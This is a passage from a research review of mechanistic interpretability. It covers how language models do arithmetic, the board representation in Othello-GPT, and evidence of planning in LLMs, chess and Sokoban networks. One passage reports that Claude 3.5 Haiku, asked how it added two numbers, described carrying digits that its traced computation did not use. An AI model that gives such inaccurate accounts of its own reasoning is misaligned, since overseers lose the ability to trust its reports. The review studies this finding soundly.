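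Activation patching revealed a circuit in which a few attention components copy the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign, and the MLP layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. This measure compares the right answer's score with the highest score of any token, so 0.96 does not mean that the circuit alone got 96% of problems right.

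High faithfulness required only about 200 units, or 1.5%, in each of those MLP layers, which is about 3,200 units per operation over 16 layers. There are about 90,000 addition problems with two numbers between 0 and 300, so the model can't have a separate unit for each one.

The researchers then looked at what makes each unit active. For 226 − 68, one of the important units is in layer 24. It responds to any subtraction with a result between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other units respond to a particular last digit, to a remainder, or to an even first number. None of these conditions is enough to pick out 158, but a few of them together can be, as in this simplified version:

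| Condition on the result | Answers still possible |
|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 31 numbers |
| Also ends in 8 | 158, 168, 178 |
| Also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 | 158 |

The real model uses many more units, and they add to the scores of likely answers instead of eliminating the others.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the top units to at least one heuristic from a list they wrote by hand. They counted a unit as matching a heuristic that should apply to *k* problems if the heuristic applied to at least 60% of the *k* problems on which the unit had the strongest effect. This threshold is demanding for "the result ends in 8", where a random unit would score 10%, but lenient for "the result is even", where a random unit would score 50%.

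Their ablations provide better evidence. When they set all the units of one heuristic type to zero, accuracy on the problems it should help with fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. The model still got most of the affected problems right, which makes sense if several heuristics contribute to each answer.

They also asked why the model makes mistakes. The problems it got wrong had more matching units than the others, contrary to their suspicion that too few heuristics applied. But in total, those units gave the right answer slightly less support.

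In Pythia, the heuristics developed gradually during training. At every stage the researchers tested, removing 25 relevant units per layer brought accuracy close to zero, so they found no sign of an earlier mechanism that the heuristics had replaced. The networks that grokked modular addition, by contrast, memorised their training sums first.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B (a slightly later version of the model above) on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%.

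They began with how the models represent a single number *a*, and found that its activations are close to a fixed matrix multiplied by this list:

*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The cosine and sine place *a* on a circle, where its position repeats every *T* numbers. Adding a straight line for *a* itself stretches the circle into a helix. Four circles, with two terms each, and one line give nine terms in total.

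To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with a reconstruction of the right number's activation. The table shows how much this raised the right answer's score at the layer where it worked best.

| Replacement | Rise in the right answer's score |
|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
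| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which activations vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix kept 86% of the real activation's effect. It also worked for numbers left out of the fitting, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula is not so flexible that it would fit any data. But the helix did worse than the nine directions when the task was to divide by 5 or multiply by 1.5, so the models' representation of numbers probably contains more than the helix.

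Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the rest of the calculation in GPT-J. Attention components, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for *a* and *b* to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for *a* + *b*, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. When the researchers replaced the inputs of the most important units with waves of the same four periods, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the units' real inputs.

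The researchers did not find out how layers 14 to 18 turn two helices into one. They suspect that the model uses the angle-sum identities, as the Clock does, but they could not isolate this step. It matters most for their conclusion because it is where the Clock and the Pizza differ. They regard the helix for the sum as compelling evidence for the Clock in all three models, but a lookup table that stored its answers as points on a helix would also produce that helix.

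The evidence is also weaker for Llama, where the sum's helix had less effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because its MLP layers are designed differently.

### How far the verdicts conflict

A unit that detects the last digit 8 can also be a unit that reads the helix. On the circle with *T* = 10, the quantity

cos(2π(*n* − 8)/10)

is 1 when *n* ends in 8, 0.81 when it ends in 7 or 9, and lower for every other digit. A unit that becomes active only above 0.9 would therefore respond to numbers ending in 8 and no others. Similarly, on the circle with *T* = 100, cos(2π(*n* − 165)/100) is above 0.58 for every number from 150 to 180. It is also above 0.58 from 50 to 80, but the helix's straight line can tell the two ranges apart. A researcher who looked only at when these units were active would call them heuristics, and one who looked at their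 inputs would call them readings of a periodic code. Both would be right.

Some of the evidence therefore favours neither account. If we remove the units that use a helix to detect "ends in 8", the model should do worse on problems whose answers end in 8. Nikankin and colleagues found the same effect for their heuristics.

GPT-J's mistakes don't distinguish the accounts either. When it gave a wrong number, the number was 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. Suppose the model scores each possible answer by how closely it matches the sum on the four circles, with equal weight for each circle. The right answer scores 4, and the wrong ones score as follows:

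| Distance from the right answer | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 1.12 | 1.49 | −0.05 | 3.81 | 3.31 |

An answer that is off by 10 matches the correct answer exactly on the three circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, since 10 is a multiple of each. The Clock should therefore make this mistake more than any other, and so should a bag of heuristics that gets the last digit right and the range slightly wrong. Column addition would also give answers that are 10 too low if the model failed to carry, but only when the last digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such sums were no more common among these mistakes than among others, which counts against column addition.

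Some of the findings are harder to reconcile. Nikankin and colleagues dropped remainders after division by 12 or 14 from their list of heuristics because no units matched them, but kept remainders after division by 3, 7, 11 and 13. Circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers don't naturally explain the ones they kept. The mismatch may partly reflect differences between models, since Nikankin and colleagues found their units mainly in Llama, while Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the circles in GPT-J.

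The main disagreement is about how the model combines the two numbers. A unit in GPT-J adds up its inputs and becomes active above a threshold. If those inputs carry separate information about *a* and *b*, the unit can't respond to every sum ending in 5 and no others. A unit that responds to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the inputs for the last two sums have the same combined total as those for the first two. So the model needs an intermediate step. It could multiply cosines and sines in the same way for every pair of digits, or have separate units for 1 and 4, for 2 and 3, and so on.

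Davies's test for Syst and List suggests that, to refute the bag of heuristics, Kantamneni and Tegmark would need to find one mechanism that combines the angles for every pair of numbers. Damaging that mechanism would disrupt both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. They could also rotate the first number's circle by half a digit. The Clock would then rotate the sum by half a digit, while a table of digit pairs would tend to jump from one entry to the next.

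To refute the Clock, Nikankin and colleagues would need either to find units for 6 + 9 that they could remove without affecting 7 + 8, or to show that the heuristics still work without the helix. The second looks unlikely in GPT-J, where removing the helix from the first number's activations did about as much damage as removing those activations entirely.

### A table of digits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

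In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found units of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a more interpretable substitute for the model's MLP layers, with 30 million *features* in place of the original units. They traced how the features affect one another on a given input, then tested the resulting explanation by altering the corresponding activations in the real model.

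For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run in parallel:

1. One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for "about 36 plus about 60" activates another for "the sum is about 92".
2. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates another for "the sum ends in 5".
3. The two results together give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

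The estimate only has to be within 5 of the right answer. If it is further off, the result will usually be wrong by exactly 10, which is GPT-J's most common mistake.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Their tracing showed no such procedure. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations in its training text, separately from learning to do it. Asking the model did not reveal which procedure it had used, a problem Quine had warned of in asking speakers about their grammar.

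The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that do not look like addition problems. In a list of astronomical observations, it helps the model predict that an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes ended at minute 45. In a citation, it helps the model work out that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, since the year before the journal's first volume was 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is consistent with a table of digits, because two numbers that end in 9 add up to a number that ends in 8.

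This is good evidence that Haiku has stored the sums of single digits separately. But people who add in columns have memorised the same table, and column addition is still a rule. Each of the table's 100 entries is used in 100 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and also in citations and astronomical tables, and it always does the same job. So for the last digit, Haiku seems to follow a rule that contains a small table. Its estimate of the sum's size is closer to a bag of heuristics, because it depends on overlapping features that each cover a rough range.

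Lindsey and colleagues' tracing gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. Finding a digit table in Haiku also doesn't show that GPT-J has one.

### Steering digits and repairing mistakes

If units for different last digits are readings of one circle, it should be easier to change a digit to one of its neighbours than to a digit on the opposite side. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, provided data on this while trying to make Llama3-8B give specific wrong answers. They switched off the 50 units most important for the current last digit and set the 50 most important for another digit to their usual values for that digit. The answer's last digit changed as intended in 81% of cases. When the original answer ended in 0, the results were:

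| New last digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 99% | 95% | 89% | 30% | 37% | 48% | 87% | 86% | 93% |

Changing 0 to 9 worked almost as well as changing 0 to 1, and on a circle both 9 and 1 are next to 0. There would be no reason to expect this if the model used ten unrelated digit detectors. Du and colleagues suggest that the helix may be responsible but leave the question for later work. The effect is not uniform, since changing 5 to 0 worked in 71% of cases although they are opposite each other. The method was also less reliable in two other Llama models, with average success rates of 49% in a smaller one and 42% in a larger one.

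The same study raises doubts about labelling units one at a time. By the matching method of Nikankin and colleagues, only 20% of 320 important units fitted any category for a digit of the result. Yet a simple classifier using all 320 units identified each digit with over 90% accuracy. Most of the information about digits was apparently in combinations of units that looked unremarkable individually.

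In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita asked whether a model uses the same units when a problem appears in a different form. They gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. They identified the important units for each format and kept those common to all three. Then they found calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared units' activations from the successful run into the failed one.

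Copying about 50 selected units per layer repaired more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the same number of random units repaired almost none. The units that produce an answer are therefore largely the same in all three formats, and a model can fail at addition in one format and still have the mechanism for it.

But we learn little from the repairs about how that machinery works. Naganna and colleagues copied activations from layer 16 onwards at the last position, where Nikankin and colleagues had found that a probe could already decode the answer, so the copied activations may simply have carried the right answer into the failed run. Transferring an intermediate result, such as the last digit of the sum, into a different problem would be more informative.

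The shared units also don't always seem to do the same thing in each format. For addition, 54% of them had exactly the same heuristic labels in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 31%. Most of the others had partly overlapping labels. The labels for addition referred much more often to the result than to the numbers being added, so many of these units may only read out a sum that earlier layers have already computed.

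### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white pieces on a 64-square board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own. The trapped pieces then flip to the player's colour. One move can flip pieces in several directions, so a list of moves does not directly show the colour of the piece on each square.

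Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the board or the rules. Nanda recounts in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that Li's team could recover the full board from the network's activations with non-linear probes, but not with linear ones.

Nanda found that linear probes do work when trained on different variables. The network represents squares as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. A piece is black if it is mine and I am playing black, or if it is yours and I am playing white. This is a form of exclusive-or, which a linear probe cannot compute from the owner and the turn, so Li's more powerful probes had to do the conversion. The case shows how an alignment map can look complicated because researchers chose the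 wrong variables.

Interventions showed that the network also uses this board. When researchers changed the activations so that a probe decoded a different owner for a square, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, got near-perfect results by changing activations along the directions found by linear probes. One square can affect the legality of moves in many other places, so its representation is a causal common factor in Davies's sense. A list of legal moves for each sequence of earlier moves would contain no shared representation of the square to edit.

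### Local rules for working out the board

These experiments did not show how Othello-GPT works out the board from the moves, or the legal moves from the board. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report, jylin, JackS, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager examined both steps and concluded that the network probably uses many independent rules that each apply to a small part of the board. They could not rule out a compact algorithm that works alongside these rules.

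They traced one of these rules in the first two layers. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, the network shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is often right, but it is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers then correct the mistake. Across many games, the network's estimate of who owned a square moved back and forth from layer to layer, as one would expect if rules that are usually right were overriding one another.

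The second step looks similar. A move is legal if at least one of 15 to 18 patterns appears around its square, and there are 1,036 such patterns in all. The researchers searched layers 4 to 6 for units that become active when one of a few patterns for a particular move is present, and found very accurate detectors for 75% of the patterns. Removing one such unit from layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and hardly affected other moves. In the last layer, removing pattern units raised the probability of the corresponding moves by about 15%, so those units suppress legal moves. Because the training games were random, the researchers suspect that this suppression keeps the predictions evenly spread over all legal moves.

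The Othello model can represent the board and still use a bag of heuristics, because the two claims concern different parts of the process. Suppose the hypothesised algorithm has only two steps, "work out the board" and "find the legal moves". The editing experiments support this algorithm, because changing the board between the steps has the right effect on the moves, but they do not test how the model carries out either step. Similarly, the helix for *a* + *b* in GPT-J shows that the model has worked out the sum, but the dispute is about how it does so.

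In the comments on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, some readers questioned the contrast between heuristics and an algorithm. One pointed out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also performs a long series of local checks. If a machine ran them all at once, an observer could easily mistake them for unrelated operations. The reader suggested counting a collection of local rules as an algorithm if a short description could generate them all.

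This correction is useful because the number of local checks alone is not evidence against a rule. But the proposed standard is too generous. List would also meet it, since the letter rules can generate its whole table. If Othello-GPT has a separate copy of the check for every square, researchers could damage or revise one copy without changing the rest. They could test this by training the network further on games in which one corner of the board has a different flipping rule. A shared rule would tend to change across the whole board, whereas with separate copies, only those for that corner would change.

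The network's design also limits what it could have learned. A person follows a game by updating the board after each move, which can take up to 60 sequential steps. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and it cannot feed the finished board from one move back into the early layers when it processes the next. Some commenters therefore thought a bag of heuristics might be close to the best solution it could learn. The network may also be unusually large for its task, which would give it room for many separate rules that a smaller network could not hold.

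The Othello model's mistakes might help show whether it uses a rule or a collection of heuristics. About one in 10,000 of its preferred moves is illegal, while a short program for the rules of Othello would make no such mistakes. The four researchers suggested checking whether these errors occur in rare positions that the local rules handle badly. The table compares this and the other evidence in the two cases.

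| Evidence | Addition | Othello | Does it distinguish a rule from heuristics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | GPT-J's wrong sums are usually off by 10 | About 0.01% of preferred moves are illegal | Not so far, though the wrong sums count against column addition |
| Probes | The answer is readable from layer 16 in Llama3-8B | The owner of each square is readable | No |
| Copying or editing activations | A helix keeps 86% of the real activation's effect in GPT-J | Editing the board changes the legal moves to match | No, but it shows that the network uses the helix or the board |
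| Ablation | Removing one heuristic type costs 29 points of accuracy in Llama3-8B | Removing a pattern unit mainly affects one move | Not for addition, where units that read a helix would give the same result; in Othello it favours separate checks |
| Tracing the steps | Haiku has a digit table and a rough estimate; the combining step in GPT-J is unknown | One local rule for ownership sometimes misfires, and later layers correct it | Yes, for the steps that researchers have traced |
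| Short description | Nine terms describe most of what GPT-J uses about a number | Nobody has found a short account of how the network works out ownership | Only if it describes how the network computes the result |

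## Evidence that a model is planning

A network that writes a poem or plays a game produces a long series of outputs, and researchers say that it plans when something about a later output influences an earlier one. This can mean at least three things, each a stronger claim than the one before. For example, a model might be about to write the second line of a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it".

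| Claim | What it means for the couplet | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | The activations already contain "rabbit" before the line begins | A probe that predicts the word much better than suitable controls do |
| Preparation | "Rabbit" influences the words that lead up to it | Changing the represented word changes the earlier words so that they suit the new ending |
| Search | The model chose "rabbit" after comparing it with other endings and the lines they would lead to | Changing the predicted consequences of one option changes which option the model picks |

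Anticipating a later output is, on its own, weak evidence that a model is planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a probe could predict many future outputs of a model that just writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although this takes no planning. Even a representation that causes a later word may not help the model prepare for it. For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would still write "is" next, so the representation isn't shaping that word to prepare for "Austin".

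The main alternative explanation to planning is a learned association. A model trained on a lot of verse may associate "carrot" and "grab it" with "rabbit", so that "rabbit" becomes active early and promotes words that often come before it. Such a model would anticipate the ending and prepare for it without comparing any options, so only evidence of search rules this explanation out.

The following studies looked for plans that exist only in a model's activations. Models can also write out a plan before they answer, but anyone can read such a plan, so it raises different questions.

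### A rhyme before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes couplets. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025), features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead.

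Suppressing "rabbit" early changed the adjective before the rhyme from one that suits a hungry animal to one that suits a habit. If Haiku wrote one word at a time and chose a rhyme only at the end, the suppression should not have affected the words in between. This is good evidence that Haiku prepared for the rhyme, at least in this couplet.

The two active words, "rabbit" and "habit", both rhyme with "grab it", so an association could activate both, and the model would use the more strongly activated one. Suppressing "rabbit" would then lead it to use "habit". The experiment therefore does not show that the model treated the words as a shortlist and chose between them based on the line each would lead to.

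### A test that applies to any text

Nainani and colleagues wanted a definition of planning that they could apply to any model and task. Suppose the model is about to write the token *y*ₙ and will later write *y*ₘ. A feature counts as planning for *y*ₘ if it meets two conditions:

1. *Future-token encoding*: the feature promotes *y*ₘ. When the researchers pass the feature's direction straight through the model's final step, *y*ₘ is among the highest-scoring tokens.
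2. *Precursor influence*: subtracting the feature at an earlier position changes *y*ₙ, changes at least one token between *y*ₙ and *y*ₘ, and removes *y*ₘ from the output.

If a feature promotes *y*ₘ but only has an effect right before the model writes *y*ₘ, they call this improvisation. They leave a case undecided if *y*ₘ already appears in the prompt, or if subtracting the feature makes the model write nonsense.

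Given the carrot couplet, Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both conditions. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last word, where they combined with features for the sound of the rhyme and for compulsion, as in "had to". So the model produced a good rhyme without planning it.

The same model did meet the conditions on some of 60 short programming problems it could solve. In one problem, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. Just before the model wrote a comma after the name of the list, a feature was already promoting the "1" it would need later. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, never wrote "1", and failed the test.

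Another of their examples is less convincing. The *n*-th tetrahedral number is *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6, and the researchers traced the "2" in the model's formula to a first-layer feature at the word "find" in the problem statement. The model processes text from left to right, so its activations at "find" can't depend on any later word. If the problem had the usual wording, "Write a function to find the *n*-th tetrahedral number", the model had not yet read "tetrahedral" when it reached "find". Suppressing the feature led to a wrong program, but a feature that is active before the model has read the task can hardly be a plan for solving it. A general association can therefore meet the two conditions without being a plan.

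### Larger models and longer distances

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it does both forward and backward planning. In *forward planning*, a representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In *backward planning*, the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. Requiring both makes their definition close to preparation.

The simplest task in one study requires planning only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an", because "accountant" comes next. The study tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. All five usually wrote "a" where it was right. Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the two smallest always wrote "a".

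In the largest model, features for "accountant" activated other features that promote "an". Setting the noun's features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five corrected many of the failures, even in the middle-sized models. This hardly affected sentences that needed "a", which is the more common article and probably the model's default.

Boosting the features for "accountant" while holding all other features fixed had a much weaker effect than when the others could change, which suggests that the noun doesn't simply promote "an" directly. The model also seems unlikely to be just treating "an accountant" as one long word, because similar features appear in sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1", where the number determines the verb. These results are good evidence of preparation over a very short distance, but not of search, since a learned link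 from each noun to its article would be enough.

Rhyming couplets require a longer plan. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with an exact rhyme. At the end of the first line, they then weakened the features for the rhyme's sound and inserted the corresponding features from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases.

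The words before the rhyme changed too, but they didn't suit the new rhyme any better than the old words had. When the last word was removed from each line and the new rhyme was kept active, the model produced the new rhyme about as often after the old words as after the new ones. The models therefore planned forward but showed little sign of planning backward.

The model's circuit helps explain this. The rhyme has little effect on how the model starts the second line. Near the end of the line, the model retrieves the sound it has to match from the first line. Occasionally a feature for a specific word became active slightly earlier. For example, the feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". This suggests that the model prepares for short phrases but not whole lines.

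### Information that a model stores but does not use

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for where models keep information about the coming rhyme. They tested fourteen models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the rhyming word fairly well from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so these models clearly anticipate the rhyme.

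To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui patched in activations from a run whose first line ended in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright", and checked whether the second line then rhymed with the new word. When they replaced the activations at the line break in every layer, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in 67% of its completions. The other thirteen models, including those in which the probes had worked well, switched in at most 7%.

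Patching the last word of the first line had a large effect in nearly all the models, for example 76% in Qwen3-32B. But replacing a word's activations in every layer amounts to giving the model a different word to rhyme with, so this effect is not evidence of a plan.

In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Five attention heads reproduced about 90% of the largest effect of patching a single layer at the line break. This result comes from only five pairs of first lines. Ma and Rui also measured only the final rhyme, so the model may have moved the rhyme's sound to the line break without choosing a word or preparing for it.

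### Why the language studies disagree

| Model | Intervention | Effect on the rhyme | Effect on the earlier words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppress "rabbit" | Changes to "habit" | Change to suit "habit" |
| Gemma-2-2B | Suppress features for "habit" | Only just before the rhyme | None |
| Qwen-3 14B | Swap rhyme sounds after the first line | Takes the new rhyme in about 40% of cases | Change, but suit the new rhyme no better |
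| Gemma-3-27B | Replace activations at the line break | Takes the new rhyme in 67% of cases | Not measured |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | Replace activations at the line break | Takes the new rhyme in 1–2% of cases | Not measured |

Some of the disagreement is due to real differences between models. Ma and Rui tested all their models with the same method, and only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Size matters, since the smaller Gemma-3 models did not rely on it, but it can't be the only cause, because Llama-3.1-70B did not rely on it either and is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B.

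Evidence of planning also varies with the task. Qwen-3 14B prepares for a noun one word away but not for a rhyme at the end of a line. Gemma-2-2B meets the two conditions of Nainani and colleagues in some programs but not in the couplet.

Much of the remaining disagreement about whether models plan comes from differing criteria. Qwen-3 14B counts as planning its couplets if only the rhyme has to change, or if some earlier word has to change too. It does not count as planning them if the earlier words must also suit the new rhyme. This last criterion is the most sensible, because almost any disturbance early in a line can change the words that follow, even without planning.

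None of these experiments tested for search. All the models are also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and planning increased with size in the Qwen-3 family, so the negative results are weak evidence about current systems.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Search is easier to test for in games, because researchers know the available moves and can calculate where each one leads. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network alone, which picks a move in a single pass.

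The study used about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version does not, so that simple heuristics were unlikely to be enough. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black must capture it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The network only has to choose the knight's move, but if it looks ahead, the square h4 should matter to that choice.

The researchers patched in activations from a slightly altered board, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square of the player's second move, such as h4, lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential unrelated square lowered them by only 0.55. A probe could also identify the second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in a network with random weights.

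The network also seems to work out what the later move would achieve. Some of its attention heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. The researchers blocked the information that flowed out of h4 through the "rook heads", which should hide the effects of a rook on that square. In 60% of the puzzles, this kind of blocking lowered the log odds of the right move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

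This is strong evidence that a future move and its consequences influence the network's current move. But Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares it with other lines.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines 609 positions in which the network was split almost evenly between two first moves. Patching a square that mattered only later in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. Search would produce this result, but so would recognising a promising pattern for each move and adding up the evidence. The probabilities of all the moves have to add up to 1, so weakening the support for one move raises the probability of the others, whatever the support consists of.

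Cruz also found that one attention head carries information back from the third, fifth and seventh moves when the pieces land in similar arrangements. A separate association for each distance would not explain why the same head handles all three. The signal from the seventh move was weak, though, and Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

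If the network chose its moves by comparing their consequences, it should rarely reject a winning line it had already found. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that it often does. They worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, it would have chosen the right move after a middle layer but chose a wrong one after the final layer. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was still working.

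In most of these puzzles the right move involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet, safe one. A second output of the network, which estimates the chance of winning, rated the position after the right move above the position after the network's chosen move in 97% of cases. When the researchers shifted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

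A general preference for safety therefore sometimes overrides look-ahead. The middle layers may still compare some lines of play. But the final choice can't simply be the move with the best predicted outcome, since the network rates the outcome of the move not chosen more highly when given the resulting position.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a small warehouse onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push may make the puzzle impossible to solve. The networks in these studies learned by trial and error and had no built-in program for predicting the results of a move. They are recurrent, meaning they keep activations from one step to the next, and they run the same three layers three times before each move.

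Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a probe to predict whether the agent would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The decoded plans became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps. In some levels, they saw the agent extend a route towards an obstacle and then replace it with a different route.

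The researchers also edited the agent's plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one, and changed the activations to mark the short route as unused and the first step of the long one as planned. The agent then took the long route in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer they edited. Similar edits to the route of a box worked in 56–81% of cases. Random changes of the same size worked in at most 34%. The researchers had specified only the start of the long route and the agent filled in the rest, which is clear evidence that it prepares its moves in advance.

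Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, obtained similar results on harder, standard levels. Their agent sometimes walks in a circle before touching any box, even though every step lowers its score. It apparently learned to do this to gain time. The decoded plans were unusually poor at the start of these circles and improved faster during them, and about 75% of the early circles disappeared when the researchers gave the agent six free steps to compute.

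Extra computing steps help, but they would also help a network that gradually improves a single plan by heuristics. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore distinguish having a plan from searching for one. Searching requires generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and selecting the best. They could not find two plans represented at the same time or a value attached to each plan, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

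Two of their other results could mean that the network evaluates its plans. Edits that would have made the agent push a box into a dead end often failed, and when the editing stopped, the agent usually went back to a better plan. However, each edit affected only one square, so the unedited squares may simply have restored the original plan.

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read much of the procedure from the weights:

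1. The network marks short pieces of route next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these pieces square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These travel back along a blocked route and weaken it.
4. Where two routes send a box in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

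In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. This is evidence of two competing plans and a mechanism that selects one of them, which the earlier study had failed to find.

A simple association between a box's position and the direction to push it can't explain these results. An obstacle far along a route changes the first push because its effect travels back through every square in between. The network therefore compares alternatives and takes account of at least one consequence, whether a route is blocked.

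However, the agent doesn't calculate how many points each route would earn. Longer routes earn fewer points, but a route's strength doesn't reflect its length. The shorter route usually wins because its two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this fact to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The agent's method fits the table's definition of search, since changing the consequences of one route changes the choice, but it doesn't fully fit a definition that requires a predicted value for every plan.

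### Unfamiliar inputs and short descriptions

Researchers can also judge the procedures in Qwen-3 14B and the Sokoban network by how well they work on unfamiliar inputs and how briefly they can be described. If Qwen-3 has a general procedure for fitting an article to the next noun, activating its feature for "accountant" in an unrelated text should produce "an accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found that this often produced the noun but rarely an article. This is only mild evidence against a general procedure, since an article may not have fitted the rest of the text. In another test, they activated features for specific words while the model continued children's stories. The model often wrote the word, but it wrote a coherent story with a phrase that led naturally to the word in only a minority of cases.

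Qwen-3's planning also lacks a very short description. Hanna and Ameisen found separate circuits for articles and couplets, and concluded that the model's planning abilities are piecemeal, with no single mechanism behind them. Each circuit may still implement a rule within its own range. The features that promote "an", for example, can serve many different nouns. But a full account would have to describe the circuits one at a time, as it would for a bag of heuristics.

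The Sokoban network does better on both tests. It was trained only on 10 × 10 boards with four boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its last stage, which accepts only that size, with a simple readout of the next move. With no retraining of the main network, it solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. These were clearly harder for it than levels no larger than those in training, of which it had solved 221 of 486, but a table of familiar boards would have solved none of the larger levels.

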